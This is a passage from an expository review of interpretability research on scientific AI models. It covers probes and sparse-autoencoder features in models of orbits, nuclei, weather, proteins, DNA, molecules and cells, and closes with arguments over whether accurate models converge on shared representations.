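In small experiments on waves in one dimension, Liu and colleagues found that the quality of the map depended on the number of bins $V$ and the number of training tokens $D$ roughly as

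$$1 - R^2 \approx 0.52\,\frac{V^{1.33}}{D^{1.15}}.$$

According to this formula, doubling the number of bins requires about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good. But with 7,000 bins and a lot of data, the improvement slowed, so more data alone might not have fixed the original model.

A simpler solution is to give the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers, so that nearby points have similar inputs. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found that bins worked better. Liu and colleagues think this is because bins round each prediction to one of a fixed set of values, which limits the buildup of errors. In a long forecast, each prediction becomes part of the input for the next, so small errors build up until the planet falls into the Sun or flies away. Liu and colleagues instead added random noise to the past positions during training, which taught the network to make good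 predictions from slightly wrong inputs. With the right amount of noise, continuous coordinates beat the best choice of bins for every amount of data they tried.

### Kepler with a long memory, Newton with a short one

Liu and colleagues got accurate orbits by using continuous coordinates and noisy training, but their network still seemed to rely on ellipses rather than forces. This changed when they reduced its context length, the number of past positions it can use. They trained linear probes to read the force and the ellipse's size, shape and orientation from the network's representations.

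| Past positions available | R² for the ellipse | R² for the force |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| 2 | about 0.9 | about 0.999 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the network given 100 past positions fits an ellipse to them and continues along it, as Kepler might have done. The network given two positions calculates the force and uses it to work out the next position, as Newton would have.

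Two positions are enough because of how force affects motion. Over a short time $\Delta t$, a planet with acceleration $a_i$ moves so that

$$r_{i+1} \approx 2r_i - r_{i-1} + a_i\,\Delta t^2.$$

The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line at the same speed. For example, a planet that has moved from 3 to 5 along one axis would reach 7. If it reaches only 6.8, the acceleration accounts for the missing 0.2. The straight-line part is simple arithmetic on the two inputs, so the only part the network really has to learn is the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass.

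This also makes the force probe easier to pass than it seems. According to the same equation, the acceleration is proportional to the next position, minus twice the current one, plus the previous one. If a representation contains all three accurately, a linear probe can recover the horizontal and vertical parts of the force from them, however the network predicted the next position. The high R² for these parts is therefore weak evidence that the network applies an inverse-square law. (The argument doesn't cover the force's overall strength, which the probes also read accurately.)

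The ellipse probes have a different weakness, which Liao and Cao (2026) demonstrate in *The Objective Decides*. They trained small networks to predict the next state of a pendulum, an orbiting body and several other systems. In the pendulum network, a linear probe recovered the energy with an R² of 1.00. They then replaced the value along the probe's direction with the value from another state and checked whether the change in the prediction correlated with the difference in energy. The correlation was −0.01. For the orbiting body, the probe's R² was 0.80 and the correlation was −0.02. The networks encoded the energy, but the direction the probe found did not control their predictions.

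For a given star and planet, the length of the ellipse's long axis depends only on the planet's energy, so Liu and colleagues' network could contain this length without using it. But Liao and Cao replaced only one direction, and they acknowledge that a network may hold other copies of the same quantity. Their networks also mostly received the full current state, which is enough to predict the next one without the energy. The ellipse is more useful to a network that has to work from 100 noisy positions. Patching the ellipse's dimensions inside such a network would directly test whether it uses them, but Liu and colleagues rely on linear probes.

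In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) kept the 7,000 bins but trained networks to represent physical quantities, then checked whether the networks' forecasts improved. Training a transformer to report each planet's angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit, improved its forecasts, even though it no longer had to report angular momentum when making them. But networks that became better at reporting a physical quantity did not always produce better orbits over long periods. This fits Liao and Cao's finding that a network can represent a quantity without using it.

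### What decides between the two theories?

Kepler's ellipses and Newton's force law describe the same paths for a single planet orbiting a star. No amount of data on such orbits could distinguish the two accounts, so the network's inductive bias determines which it learns. When the network has 100 noisy positions, it can average out much of the noise by fitting one curve to all of them. There is almost nothing to average with only two positions, so it has to use the local motion.

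Liu and colleagues found that longer contexts gave more accurate forecasts. A researcher who chose between their designs by accuracy alone would choose the one that represents ellipses best and might never look for forces. Liu and colleagues tried a context of two positions because they knew that in Newton's mechanics the next position depends only on the last two. They describe this as a minimal assumption that nature follows simple local rules. It is much weaker than assuming the law of gravitation, but they took the number two from the theory they hoped the network would find. With an unfamiliar system, they would have to try several lengths and have some reason besides accuracy to prefer a short one.

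A good reason to want a network to learn the force law would be that the law works in more situations. If a second planet pulled the first off its ellipse, a network that had learned the law could in principle add the second force, while a network that only continued ellipses would predict the wrong path. Liu and colleagues speculate that learning the law would improve performance in unfamiliar situations. Their data would not be enough to learn the whole law, because every star had the same mass, so the network could not learn how the force depends on that mass.

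### Recovering gravitation from the solar system

In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022) obtained Newton's formula for gravity from a neural network. They used a graph network, which represents objects as points and the relations between them as links. The points were the Sun, the planets and 22 moons, and every pair was linked.

For each pair of bodies, a small neural network takes their masses and the displacement between them, and outputs an interaction. The program adds up all the interactions on a body and divides the total by the body's mass to get its acceleration. It starts without the true masses and fits them, along with the network's parameters, to 30 years of positions at half-hour intervals.

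The researchers then recorded 500 examples of the small network's inputs and outputs and ran symbolic regression on them. Out of more than 100 million candidate formulas, the one with the best balance of accuracy and simplicity was

$$\vec{F} = -\frac{G M_1 M_2}{r^3}\,\vec{r}.$$

This is Newton's law with the direction included. The vector $\vec{r}$ has length $r$, which cancels one of the three factors of $r$ in the denominator. The program's fitted masses were wrong by 9.1% on average. When the researchers replaced the small network with the formula and fitted the masses again, the average error fell to 1.6%.

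The formula also predicted orbits better than the network it came from, whose predicted orbits drifted from the true ones after several months. With the new masses, the formula did as well as Newton's law with the correct masses. The search for a simple formula removed the network's small errors, so replacing the network with something readable improved accuracy, even though people often expect such a replacement to reduce it.

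Much of Newton's physics was built into the design. Dividing the total by the mass is his second law of motion, and the researchers imposed his third law by making the interactions within each pair equal and opposite. *Learning Symbolic Physics with Graph Networks* (2019), which introduced an earlier version of the method, notes that the two main parts of a graph network correspond to forces and to how they add up. Lemos and colleagues also rotated the data at random during training, so that no direction was special. They say they could not have recovered the law without such assumptions.

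Even their choice of units helped. They gave the network the logarithm of the distance and had it produce the logarithm of the force, and in those terms Newton's law is

$$\log F = \log(G M_1 M_2) - 2\log r.$$

For any given pair of bodies, this is a straight line with a slope of −2, which is easy for a network to learn.

The data may have helped too. NASA's Horizons system calculated the positions, at half-hour intervals over 30 years, from models of the solar system's gravity that scientists had fitted to observations. The orbits in the training data therefore already followed the known law more closely than raw observations would have.

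The program still had to find that the force weakens with the square of the distance, is proportional to both masses and points along the line between the bodies. Together these make up the law of gravitation, so the program did recover the law, but this was only the last step in Newton's reasoning. Vafa and colleagues' transformer had to find the framework as well as the law.

Researchers have also used the method on a problem whose answer they did not know. According to *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (2025), it produced a new formula from a detailed simulation of dark matter, the unseen material that makes up most of the matter in the universe. The formula uses the masses of nearby structures to predict how concentrated the dark matter is. Here too, the researchers trained the network to pass as little information as possible between its parts, so that a simple formula would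 be easier to find.

### Patterns in the masses of nuclei

An atomic nucleus contains $Z$ protons and $N$ neutrons, or $A = Z + N$ particles in total. Its binding energy is the energy needed to pull them all apart. Since the 1930s, physicists have estimated this with the semi-empirical mass formula, which treats the nucleus as a drop of liquid:

$$E_B = c_1 A - c_2 A^{2/3} - c_3\frac{Z(Z-1)}{\sqrt[3]{A}} - c_4\frac{(N-Z)^2}{A} + \delta(N,Z).$$

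The constants $c_1$ to $c_4$ come from fitting the formula to measurements. The first term grows with the drop's volume, because each particle attracts its neighbours. The second corrects for particles at the surface, which have fewer neighbours, and the third for the electrical repulsion between protons. The fourth reduces the energy when the numbers of protons and neutrons are unequal. The last adds a little when both numbers are even and subtracts a little when both are odd, because protons and neutrons each tend to form pairs.

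Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *From Neurons to Neutrons*, trained networks on data for 3,363 nuclei. Each possible number of protons or neutrons had its own token with a random initial vector, so the initial vectors contained no information about the order of the numbers or which ones were even. After training, the vectors were largely in numerical order along a helix, with even numbers separated from odd ones.

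The researchers then looked at the layer just before the output. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a representation varies most, and compared the components with terms from nuclear theory. The largest component rose steadily with the size of the nucleus, like the volume term. Another switched between even and odd numbers, like the pairing term. A third had a staircase pattern that is absent from the mass formula but resembles a correction from the shell model of the nucleus. In that model, protons and neutrons fill shells, and nuclei with full shells (at "magic numbers" such as 20, 28, 50 and 82) are especially stable.

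The match with the volume term is the least informative because several terms grow with the size of the nucleus, so a component that resembles one of them will resemble the others. The even–odd and staircase patterns are much more distinctive. Kitouni and colleagues also altered the helix to see how the predictions changed. Stretching it shifted the predictions much as a larger volume term would, and widening it had an effect like that of a larger fourth term. The network therefore uses the helix, although the researchers say in an appendix that they don't fully understand how.

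The networks with a helix had been trained with weight decay, a standard penalty on large parameters, and this design choice also affected the result. A network trained without weight decay arranged the numbers along a continuous curve with no helix and predicted unseen nuclei about as well.

In the solar system study, Lemos and colleagues put some of Newton's physics into their network, whereas Kitouni and colleagues used nuclear theory afterwards, to decide which patterns to look for and what to call them. Someone who didn't know the shell model would have seen only a staircase. Physicists were once in that position, when they had noticed in their measurements that certain nuclei were unusually stable but could not yet explain it with shells. The network seems to have found the pattern that needed explaining, but not the explanation.

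Kitouni and colleagues also used symbolic regression to turn two of the components into a formula for the binding energy, which in keV is roughly

$$E_B \approx (7{,}926 - 0.088\,Z^2)\,\big[A + 2.5\sin(0.2Z - 0.13N + 0.25)\big] - 171{,}300 \times 0.97^N + 95{,}800.$$

The new formula's typical error was about 4,600 keV, compared with 8,000 keV for the older mass formula on the same data. (The binding energy of uranium-238 is about 1.8 million keV.) Part of the new formula makes physical sense. Each particle contributes roughly 7,900 keV, and that contribution shrinks as the number of protons grows, as expected if protons repel each other. The formula also includes a sine wave, which has no obvious meaning. A person can state the new formula and calculate with it, but it explains less about nuclei than the older one, despite being more accurate.

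In *Bridging Ab Initio Symmetries and Global Nuclear Masses with Interpretable Neural Networks*, Dang, Espinoza and colleagues (2026) tried to make a network both accurate and physically meaningful by building in more theory. They trained it to predict only the errors of the mass formula. Its correction is a weighted sum of five quantities that theorists derive from symmetries of the nucleus, and the network sets the weights for each nucleus. On 71 nuclei outside its training data, the typical error was 412 keV. Trained on a fifth of the data, the network was still more accurate than two more conventional ones trained on four fifths.

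Dang and colleagues describe the result as a transparent formula because anyone can look up how much each quantity contributes to a given nucleus. But the network can assign five new weights to every nucleus, and the weighted quantities only have to add up to the correct total. If the correction is 6 and two of the quantities are 2 and 3, weights of 3 and 0 give the right answer, and so do weights of 0 and 2. Training will produce one combination, partly because a network tends to vary its weights smoothly from one nucleus to the next, but another might predict the masses equally well and attribute the correction to a different symmetry. Training the network several times from different starting points would show how far the five contributions can be trusted.

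## Which scientific concepts appear inside models of genomes, cells, molecules and weather?

Researchers who studied orbits and nuclei had formulas to look for. Nobody has a short formula for a hurricane or a living cell, so researchers search weather and biology models for concepts that scientists already have names for, such as cyclone, gene and binding site. They mostly use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to list a model's features.

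### A cyclone feature, from activation to intervention

GraphCast, DeepMind's weather model, learned from 40 years of past weather and forecasts the whole globe six hours at a time. It uses a mesh of 40,962 points covering the Earth. Each point has a vector of 512 numbers, which the model updates in 16 rounds using information from linked points. In *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, MacMillan and Ouellette (2025) trained an SAE on the vectors from the eighth round. The SAE had 4,096 features, at most 32 of which could be active at any one point.

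Because a feature has a value at every point, researchers can draw it as a map. To find one for tropical cyclones, MacMillan and Ouellette used a dataset in which people had marked cyclones on weather maps. For each feature, they trained a simple probe to predict from that feature alone whether a point lay in a cyclone. They scored each probe by

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R},$$

where $P$ is the share of flagged points that really are in a cyclone, and $R$ is the share of cyclone points that the probe flags. Feature 3243 did best, with a score of 0.48. It was active in cyclones in every major ocean basin, and it followed individual storms such as Hurricane Ida in 2021.

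The best of the 512 original numbers scored only 0.01. MacMillan and Ouellette describe this as essentially random, which seems too harsh, because only about one point in 10,000 is in a cyclone and random flagging would score at most 0.0002. Flagging 2% of the globe, including every cyclone, would score 0.01. The original numbers may therefore contain information about cyclones, but they also respond to many other things, and the SAE feature is much more specific.

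A feature could match cyclones and still detect something simpler, such as strongly rotating air. It could also have no effect on the forecast. MacMillan and Ouellette therefore multiplied the feature's value by $1 + \gamma$ and let GraphCast continue. An SAE does not rebuild a vector perfectly, so they added the reconstruction error back. The combined effect is to replace the vector $v$ at each point with

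$$v' = v + \gamma\,\alpha\,w,$$

where $\alpha$ is the feature's value at that point and $w$ is its direction. If $\alpha$ is 4 and $\gamma$ is 0.5, this adds $2w$. Where the feature is inactive, nothing changes.

They started with the weather on 28 August 2021, when Ida was strengthening rapidly, and made the change at each of 40 steps covering ten days. Between −0.5 and 0.5, higher values of $\gamma$ made the predicted storm stronger, with faster winds and lower pressure. At 0.5, the storm grew unrealistically strong. With the other settings, it kept roughly to its original path and still weakened over land. The other cyclones they tested responded similarly.

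They also checked whether the altered storms obeyed the physics of real ones. Around the eye of a hurricane, the pressure difference that pushes air inwards roughly balances the two effects that push it outwards:

$$g\,\frac{\partial Z}{\partial r} = \frac{v_\theta^2}{r} + f v_\theta.$$

Here $Z$ is the height of a surface of equal pressure, $r$ is the distance from the eye, $v_\theta$ is the speed of the wind circling it, $g$ is the strength of gravity and $f$ measures the effect of the Earth's rotation. For moderate changes, the winds calculated from the altered pressures matched those GraphCast predicted. The feature therefore controls the storm's overall intensity, not just its wind speed.

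This is good evidence that GraphCast uses the feature, but it may not show how completely the feature represents a cyclone, because, as MacMillan and Ouellette point out, later rounds might have repaired an inconsistent change. The method also cannot show whether the feature would create a cyclone in calm weather, since it changes nothing where the feature is inactive. Scaling other features that are active in storms would help show whether the intensity depends on this feature in particular.

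The evidence for other weather features is weaker. Two of them follow the extent of Arctic and Antarctic sea ice through the year, although GraphCast neither receives nor predicts sea ice. MacMillan and Ouellette think the model infers it, but acknowledge they have shown only a correlation. Sea ice has such a strong yearly cycle that any feature related to the season or to polar temperatures would follow it too. A better test would be to check whether the features are unusually low in years with little ice for the season.

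A sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on a version of GraphCast with random parameters also produced features with daily and yearly cycles, because those cycles are in the weather data. This SAE's strongest features mostly marked fixed regions of the globe, while those from the trained model looked much more like weather. But some of the trained model's features matched the layout of its mesh, in which only some points have long-distance links. People can understand these features, but they reflect GraphCast's design rather than the atmosphere.

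### Binding sites, motifs and viral insertions

*InterPLM* (Simon and Zou, 2024) trained SAEs, each with more than 10,000 features, on a small version of ESM-2, the protein language model that ESMFold builds on. This version has six layers and represents each amino acid with 320 numbers. The paper compared the SAE features with 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot, a database that records the known parts of proteins, such as binding sites and recurring structural motifs. A feature matched a concept if its F1 score was above 0.5 on two separate sets of proteins.

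Up to 2,548 SAE features per layer of ESM-2 matched Swiss-Prot concepts, covering up to 143 concepts. At most 46 of ESM-2's own neurons per layer did, covering 15. When Simon and Zou shuffled ESM-2's parameters and trained new SAEs on the result, no features matched a Swiss-Prot concept, although hundreds responded to particular amino acids. This test therefore distinguishes a trained model from a random one, which many tests of language-model features fail to do.

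Some of the labels are broader than the features they describe. One feature responds to two positions in a tyrosine recombinase domain, a region hundreds of amino acids long. It finds only 1.1% of the amino acids in these domains, so its ordinary F1 score would be very low. Simon and Zou count a domain as found if the feature is active anywhere inside it, and by that measure it finds 100% of the domains. This is reasonable, but a biologist can then learn from the label only where the feature is active, not what it detects there. Features with the same label can also respond to different things. Three features matched the barrel-shaped part of a family of bacterial receptors, with scores of 0.998, 0.793 and 0.611, and the two weaker ones also responded to similar barrels in other proteins.

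Simon and Zou also changed the values of selected features. This altered ESM-2's predictions in interpretable ways, even at positions where they had not intervened, so those features influence the output. Teams led by Etowah Adams and Onkar Gujral also applied SAEs to protein language models in 2025. *Attribution-Based Diagnostics for Single-Cell Foundation Models* (Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues, 2026) reports that such work has found features related to protein structure, chemistry and function.

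Evo 2 is a similar model for DNA. Its developers reported features for the boundaries of exons (the parts of a gene that remain after a cell edits its RNA copy) and for prophages (viral DNA inserted into a bacterium's genome). *LAMBDA*, a benchmark for detecting prophages, tested the prophage feature on its own set of genomes. The feature was active almost exclusively in the prophages in some genomes, but was noisy or active in the wrong places in others.

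The feature averaged 0.636 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.680 for a classifier built on Evo 2. That is a good result for a single feature from an SAE trained without labels. But a label that fits the genomes where researchers first noticed a feature may fit other genomes only partly. The benchmark also tested only how well the label fits, not whether Evo 2 uses the feature to make predictions.

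### Rings, branches and bonds

Chemists can write a molecule as a line of text in a notation called SMILES. Parentheses enclose a side branch, and a repeated digit marks two atoms that join to close a ring. Cyclohexane, a ring of six carbon atoms, is written C1CCCCC1. A model that writes SMILES has to close every ring and branch it opens and avoid giving any atom too many bonds.

In *Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers*, Varadi, Marosi and Antal (2025) trained a transformer on about 300 million molecules. They then examined its attention heads, the parallel parts of an attention step, each with its own weights. They measured how strongly each head attended to the symbol that had opened a ring or branch, then removed heads one at a time. With all its heads, the model almost always wrote valid molecules.

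| Head removed | Attention to the opening symbol | Valid molecules afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Ring head in an earlier layer | 3% | 25.4% |
| Ring head in a later layer | 31% | 79.6% |
| Branch head | 49% | 63.7% |
| Random heads, on average | not measured | 90.3% |

The ring head that attends to the correct digit matters much less than the one that hardly attends to it, so using attention weights to choose the more important head would have given the wrong answer. The earlier head cannot be using the later one's result at the same step, because it runs first. Varadi and colleagues suggest that it applies a rule of thumb while later heads keep track of open rings, but they do not identify the rule.

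The number of bonds an atom can form is a chemical property, unlike rings and branches in SMILES, which are partly notation. Carbon normally forms four bonds, so a carbon atom with one single bond has room for three more. A linear probe on a middle layer of the model predicted this remaining number with 99.1% accuracy. When Varadi and colleagues shifted the representation along the probe's direction, the model gave double and triple bonds a higher probability and single bonds a lower one, but it rarely changed its choice of bond. The model therefore seems to use the remaining number, though other information usually determines which bond it chooses.

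An SAE also found features for familiar groups of atoms. One responds to the second nitrogen in urea, and another to fluorine attached to an aromatic ring. To test whether features represent the molecule or just its text, the researchers rewrote the text for the same molecules, starting from different atoms. Almost all the same features were active in the first layer, but more of them changed in later layers, so many of the later features depend on the order of the text. This may be partly because the model had trained on only one standard way of writing each molecule, so the new versions were unfamiliar.

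### Genes that vary together

Single-cell models such as Geneformer and scGPT, each trained on about 30 million cells or more, use measurements of how active each gene is in an individual cell. Biologists want to use these models to predict the effects of switching off a gene, which depend on which genes regulate which. Proteins called transcription factors turn genes up or down. If one factor turns up both gene B and gene C, the activity of B and C will rise and fall together in the data, but switching off B may do nothing to C. A model can use such joint variation to predict gene activity in normal cells well and still fail to predict the effect of switching off a gene.

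In *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, Kendiukhov (2026) trained SAEs on every layer of Geneformer and scGPT. Kendiukhov labeled each feature by checking whether the 20 genes that activated it most overlapped with a known set, such as the genes involved in cell division, more than expected by chance. Of the 82,525 features in Geneformer, 52.4% matched at least one set, compared with 31.0% of the 24,527 in scGPT.

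He then removed 50 well-labelled features from Geneformer, one at a time. In the median case, predictions for genes that fitted the label changed 2.36 times as much as predictions for other genes, and the ratio was above ten for six features. Geneformer therefore uses at least some of these features roughly as their labels suggest.

The results for regulation were much worse. Kendiukhov tested the features using experiments in which biologists had reduced the activity of one gene at a time. The features responded specifically to the known targets of only three of 48 transcription factors. If he tested each factor at the usual 5% level, two or three would pass by chance. Training the SAE on cells from several tissues raised the number to five. Kendiukhov concludes that the limit lies in the models' representations. But this control changed only the SAE's training data, so the SAE method could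 still be missing regulatory information.

Attention did no better in a companion study that Kendiukhov describes. The attention between two genes in these models reflected how the genes vary together. Simple properties of individual genes were better than attention at predicting which genes an experiment would affect, and adding attention scores did not improve the predictions. Removing the attention heads that seemed to represent regulation had no effect on the models' behaviour.

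Rezaei Jafari and colleagues cite several benchmarks in which single-cell models did not consistently beat simpler methods at predicting the results of experiments that alter genes. In one, Constantin Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found in 2025 that deep learning did not yet outperform simple linear baselines. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also trained a model based on scGPT on simulated experiments in cells with 128 genes, where they knew every regulatory link. Its typical error was 0.855, compared with 0.606 for a baseline that predicted the same average response whichever gene was altered. The model did better on the genes that changed most.

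The researchers then used an attribution method to score how much an altered gene contributed to the prediction for every other gene. In one test, they assumed that a biologist knew the regulatory links only for the six genes that responded most to each alteration. The scores identified true targets better than choosing at random, but they matched the real network no better than randomly rewired networks in which every gene kept its number of regulators and targets. The scores identified genes that respond strongly, but did not show which ones the altered gene regulates directly. When the researchers used the full set of links, one type of score matched direct targets in the real network slightly better than in the rewired ones, so the model may have learned a little about regulation.

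Single-cell models do use familiar biology when identifying a cell's type, which is an easier task. The attribution scores ranked biologists' established marker genes far higher than a ranking by gene activity did. For closely related types of blood cell that share markers, the shared markers mattered mainly in combination with other genes. A model can identify cell types well by learning which genes vary together, because that pattern reflects a cell's type.

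### Physical features that do not stay matched

Walrus is a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on simulations of 19 physical systems, including ordinary fluids, plasmas and sound. *Sparse Probes and Murky Physics* (Rosenfeld and Sonnewald, 2026) cites a 2025 paper in which Rio Alexa Fear and colleagues steered Walrus and claimed causal control of physical concepts across different systems. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald instead trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on one of the model's middle layers and looked for features that match known physics.

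They chose a simple case, shear flow, in which neighbouring layers of fluid slide past each other and may curl into whirls. To sort through 22,528 features, they used enstrophy, which measures the total amount of spinning in a flow:

$$\mathcal{E} = \int |\omega|^2\,dx,$$

where $\omega$ is how fast the fluid rotates at each point. In their main simulation, the best feature had a rank correlation of 0.85 with enstrophy over time. When they shuffled the enstrophy values, only 1% of correlations exceeded 0.30. But so many of the real features exceeded it (about 10% according to the main text, 6% according to a caption) that the match did little to single out any of them.

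The threshold of 0.30 is probably also too low. Enstrophy and many other quantities change gradually as a flow develops, so two unrelated quantities can correlate strongly because both drift in one direction. Shuffling the values removes this drift and makes high correlations look rarer than they are. Shifting the whole enstrophy curve in time would be a fairer comparison. When the researchers used enstrophy's rate of change, the best correlation was 0.50, barely above that test's threshold of 0.48.

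Maps of the features were no clearer. Early in two of the simulations, the same features marked the same parts of the flow, such as one side of a boundary between layers. Later this consistency disappeared, and a feature that marked one whirl might not mark another of similar shape. In a third simulation, even the best features had no coherent pattern.

Rosenfeld and Sonnewald don't conclude that Walrus has failed to learn physics. They examined one layer with one SAE, whose features may divide the model's representation in an unhelpful way. Walrus may also represent the flow through quantities physicists don't normally use. The steering result could be compatible with theirs, since a direction that changes the output doesn't have to match any single SAE feature. GraphCast's cyclone feature was also easier to identify, because people had already marked where the cyclones were. Rosenfeld and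 Sonnewald compared their features with a single number for the whole flow at each moment, and many different features could track that number.

### Features that match nothing on the list

Researchers usually name features by comparing them with existing annotations, so they mostly find concepts that scientists already have. The share of features that match an annotation depends on the model, the set of annotations and the definition of a match.

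| Model | What counted as a match | Features that matched |
|---|---|---|
| ESM-2 (proteins) | F1 above 0.5 for one of 433 Swiss-Prot concepts | Under 20% |
| Geneformer (cells) | Top 20 genes overlap with a known set | 52.4% |
| scGPT (cells) | Same as for Geneformer | 31.0% |
| AlphaEarth (satellite data) | AUC of at least 0.65 for a class in one of 20 groups | 20% |
| Walrus (fluids) | Correlation with enstrophy above 0.30 | 6% or 10% |

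These figures do not measure how much of each model people understand. Geneformer's is high partly because its features had five large databases to match, and a feature needed only one match. AlphaEarth's is low partly for a mathematical reason, which Benson and colleagues explain. Suppose that a feature is simply on or off, and is on for a share $p$ of the land in some class and a share $q$ of other land. Then

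$$\mathrm{AUC} = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + p - q),$$

so an AUC of 0.65 requires $p$ to exceed $q$ by at least 0.3. But the average feature in their SAE is active on only 1.6% of land. A feature that detected olive groves perfectly would not match "cropland", because olive groves are much less than 30% of all cropland.

A feature without a match may therefore still be meaningful. Matches can also be misleading, since a sparse autoencoder with fixed random directions had 234 features that matched at least one group, compared with 136 for the trained one.

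Simon and Zou identified some of the ESM-2 features that matched no Swiss-Prot label. One cluster of these features responds to glycosyltransferases, well-known enzymes that attach sugars to other molecules. Sometimes a feature is active on a protein whose database entry lacks the matching annotation, and Simon and Zou use such cases to suggest annotations that curators may have missed. They also describe some features as potentially new protein motifs, which biologists would have to confirm by other means.

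For features that Swiss-Prot doesn't cover, Claude wrote descriptions based on 40 example proteins and their database entries. These were scored in the usual way, by how well they predicted a feature's activity. The descriptions can vary much more than labels from a fixed list. But they also draw on published biology, so Claude may describe an unfamiliar pattern using the nearest familiar term.

Other features may be subdivisions of a known concept. Benson and colleagues examined three features that are active on woody vegetation. For one, 80% of the places where it was most active had a tropical rainforest climate, and for another, 91% had a subarctic or continental one. The SAE may have divided forests into types without anyone naming them, or the features may just mark different parts of the world. When the researchers divided forested land into random compact regions of the same size,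 these matched the climate and vegetation maps about as well as the features did. Only data from the ground could show whether the features separate types of forest.

The choice of features to alter has the same bias as the choice of labels. MacMillan and Ouellette altered a feature found with cyclone maps, and Kendiukhov removed only features with many annotations. Neither experiment shows whether unlabelled features affect the predictions more or less than labelled ones. Researchers could find out by removing features at random, labelled or not, and studying those whose removal changes the output most.

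## Do better models become more alike, and more like us?

GraphCast has a feature for cyclones, but another accurate weather model might predict them without such a feature. One view is that accurate models converge because they all describe the same world, which has one structure, so their concepts should also approach those of good human theories. The opposing view is that many different models fit the same data about equally well, so a model's accuracy reveals little about its strategy.

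### One best representation, or many good ones?

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on one statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's prisoners, who see only shadows on the wall of a cave. A photograph and its caption are like two shadows of one event. The paper gives three reasons to expect convergence: fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, and networks tend towards simple solutions.

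They also prove that convergence would happen in an idealised world. Suppose a network learns to judge whether two observations, $a$ and $b$, occurred close together in time. Under one common training method, the best representation makes the similarity between them equal, up to a constant, to

$$\log \frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)},$$

where $P(a,b)$ is the probability that they occur together. If they coincide four times as often as chance would predict, the similarity is log 4, or about 1.39. If every event has exactly one image and one caption, the captions coincide exactly as often as the images do. A network trained on text and one trained on images would then learn the same similarities. But real captions leave things out, and Huh and colleagues acknowledge that a picture cannot easily convey a belief in freedom of speech.

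In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, John Wentworth proposes that for most systems, only a small summary of the details matters to anything far away. For a gas, this might be its temperature and pressure rather than the position of every molecule. He thinks these summaries are the concepts people typically use, and that many kinds of mind would learn roughly the same ones. One reader replied that different cultures, and even researchers in the same field, form different abstractions although their brains are nearly identical.

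The statistician Leo Breiman described the opposing idea in 2001. He named it the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. According to *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025), he highlighted how the importance of each input can vary between equally good models of the same data. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) quotes his warning that two such models can "give different pictures of nature's mechanism". If $L(f)$ is the error of model $f$ and $f^*$ is the best model, the Rashomon set contains every model whose error is within a small margin $\epsilon$ of the best:

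$$R_\epsilon = \{\, f : L(f) \leq L(f^*) + \epsilon \,\}.$$

The transformers that learned two ways to sort a list belong to one such set. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out that even a perfect explanation of a network describes only one arbitrary member of its set.

Both ideas can be right if the set shrinks as a model has to do more tasks. Huh and colleagues expect convergence only among models that perform well on many tasks, and they give protein structure prediction, a narrow task, as a possible exception. Many scientific models are similarly narrow.

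### Counting shared neighbours

Researchers can't compare two networks number by number, because the first number in one representation need not correspond to the first in the other. But they can compare which items each network represents as similar. They give both networks the same $n$ items and find each item's $k$ nearest neighbours in each representation. If these sets are $N_A(i)$ and $N_B(i)$ for item $i$, the overlap score is

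$$m = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_A(i) \cap N_B(i)|}{k}.$$

For example, suppose network A places five animals along a line, with the dog at 0, the wolf at 1, the cat at 3, the trout at 10 and the salmon at 12. Network B has the dog at 0, the cat at 1, the wolf at 6, the trout at 9 and the salmon at 10. A seems to group animals by kinship, while B separates pets from wild animals. With two neighbours each, the sets are:

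| Animal | Neighbours in A | Neighbours in B | Share in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | wolf, cat | cat, wolf | 1 |
| Wolf | dog, cat | trout, salmon | 0 |
| Cat | wolf, dog | dog, wolf | 1 |
| Trout | salmon, cat | salmon, wolf | 0.5 |
| Salmon | trout, cat | trout, wolf | 0.5 |

The average is 0.6. Unrelated networks would average $k/(n-1)$, which is 0.5 here, so these two agree only a little more than they would by chance. The score also doesn't measure distances. If A placed both fish a thousand units further away, every animal would keep the same neighbours, so the score would not change.

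Huh and colleagues found that better language models agreed more with vision models. They used 1,024 images and captions from Wikipedia and compared each item's ten nearest neighbours in the two kinds of model. The highest score was 0.16, far above the chance level of about 0.01 but also far below 1. They leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a major difference.

### Fifty-nine models of matter

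Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*, compared 59 models, including models of molecules, materials and proteins and some general language models. Their main measure was related to the overlap score. Models that read molecules as text and models that use the positions of atoms agreed more closely than the vision and language models had. Models of protein sequence and models of protein structure agreed about twice as closely as those two groups did, which fits with the partly interchangeable representations in folding networks. The more accurately a model predicted the energies of materials, the more its representation resembled the most accurate model's.

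The researchers suggest that the models are learning a common representation of physical reality, but much of the agreement reflects their training data. Models with different designs trained on the same materials were more alike than models with the same design trained on different materials. The energy test also used materials from a dataset that the most accurate model had trained on. Training on that dataset gave other models an advantage in accuracy and, separately, tended to make them resemble the best model. Training data can't be the whole explanation, because the trend also appeared among models that shared a design and training data and differed only in size.

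Many of the models learned from energies calculated with density functional theory, an approximation to quantum mechanics, so they could be converging partly on the approximation's errors. The models that read molecules as text are some evidence that the agreement is not purely an artifact, since they did not train on these energies. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects more generally that the evidence for convergence fits a modest claim about shared statistical structure and does not establish that models are recovering reality itself.

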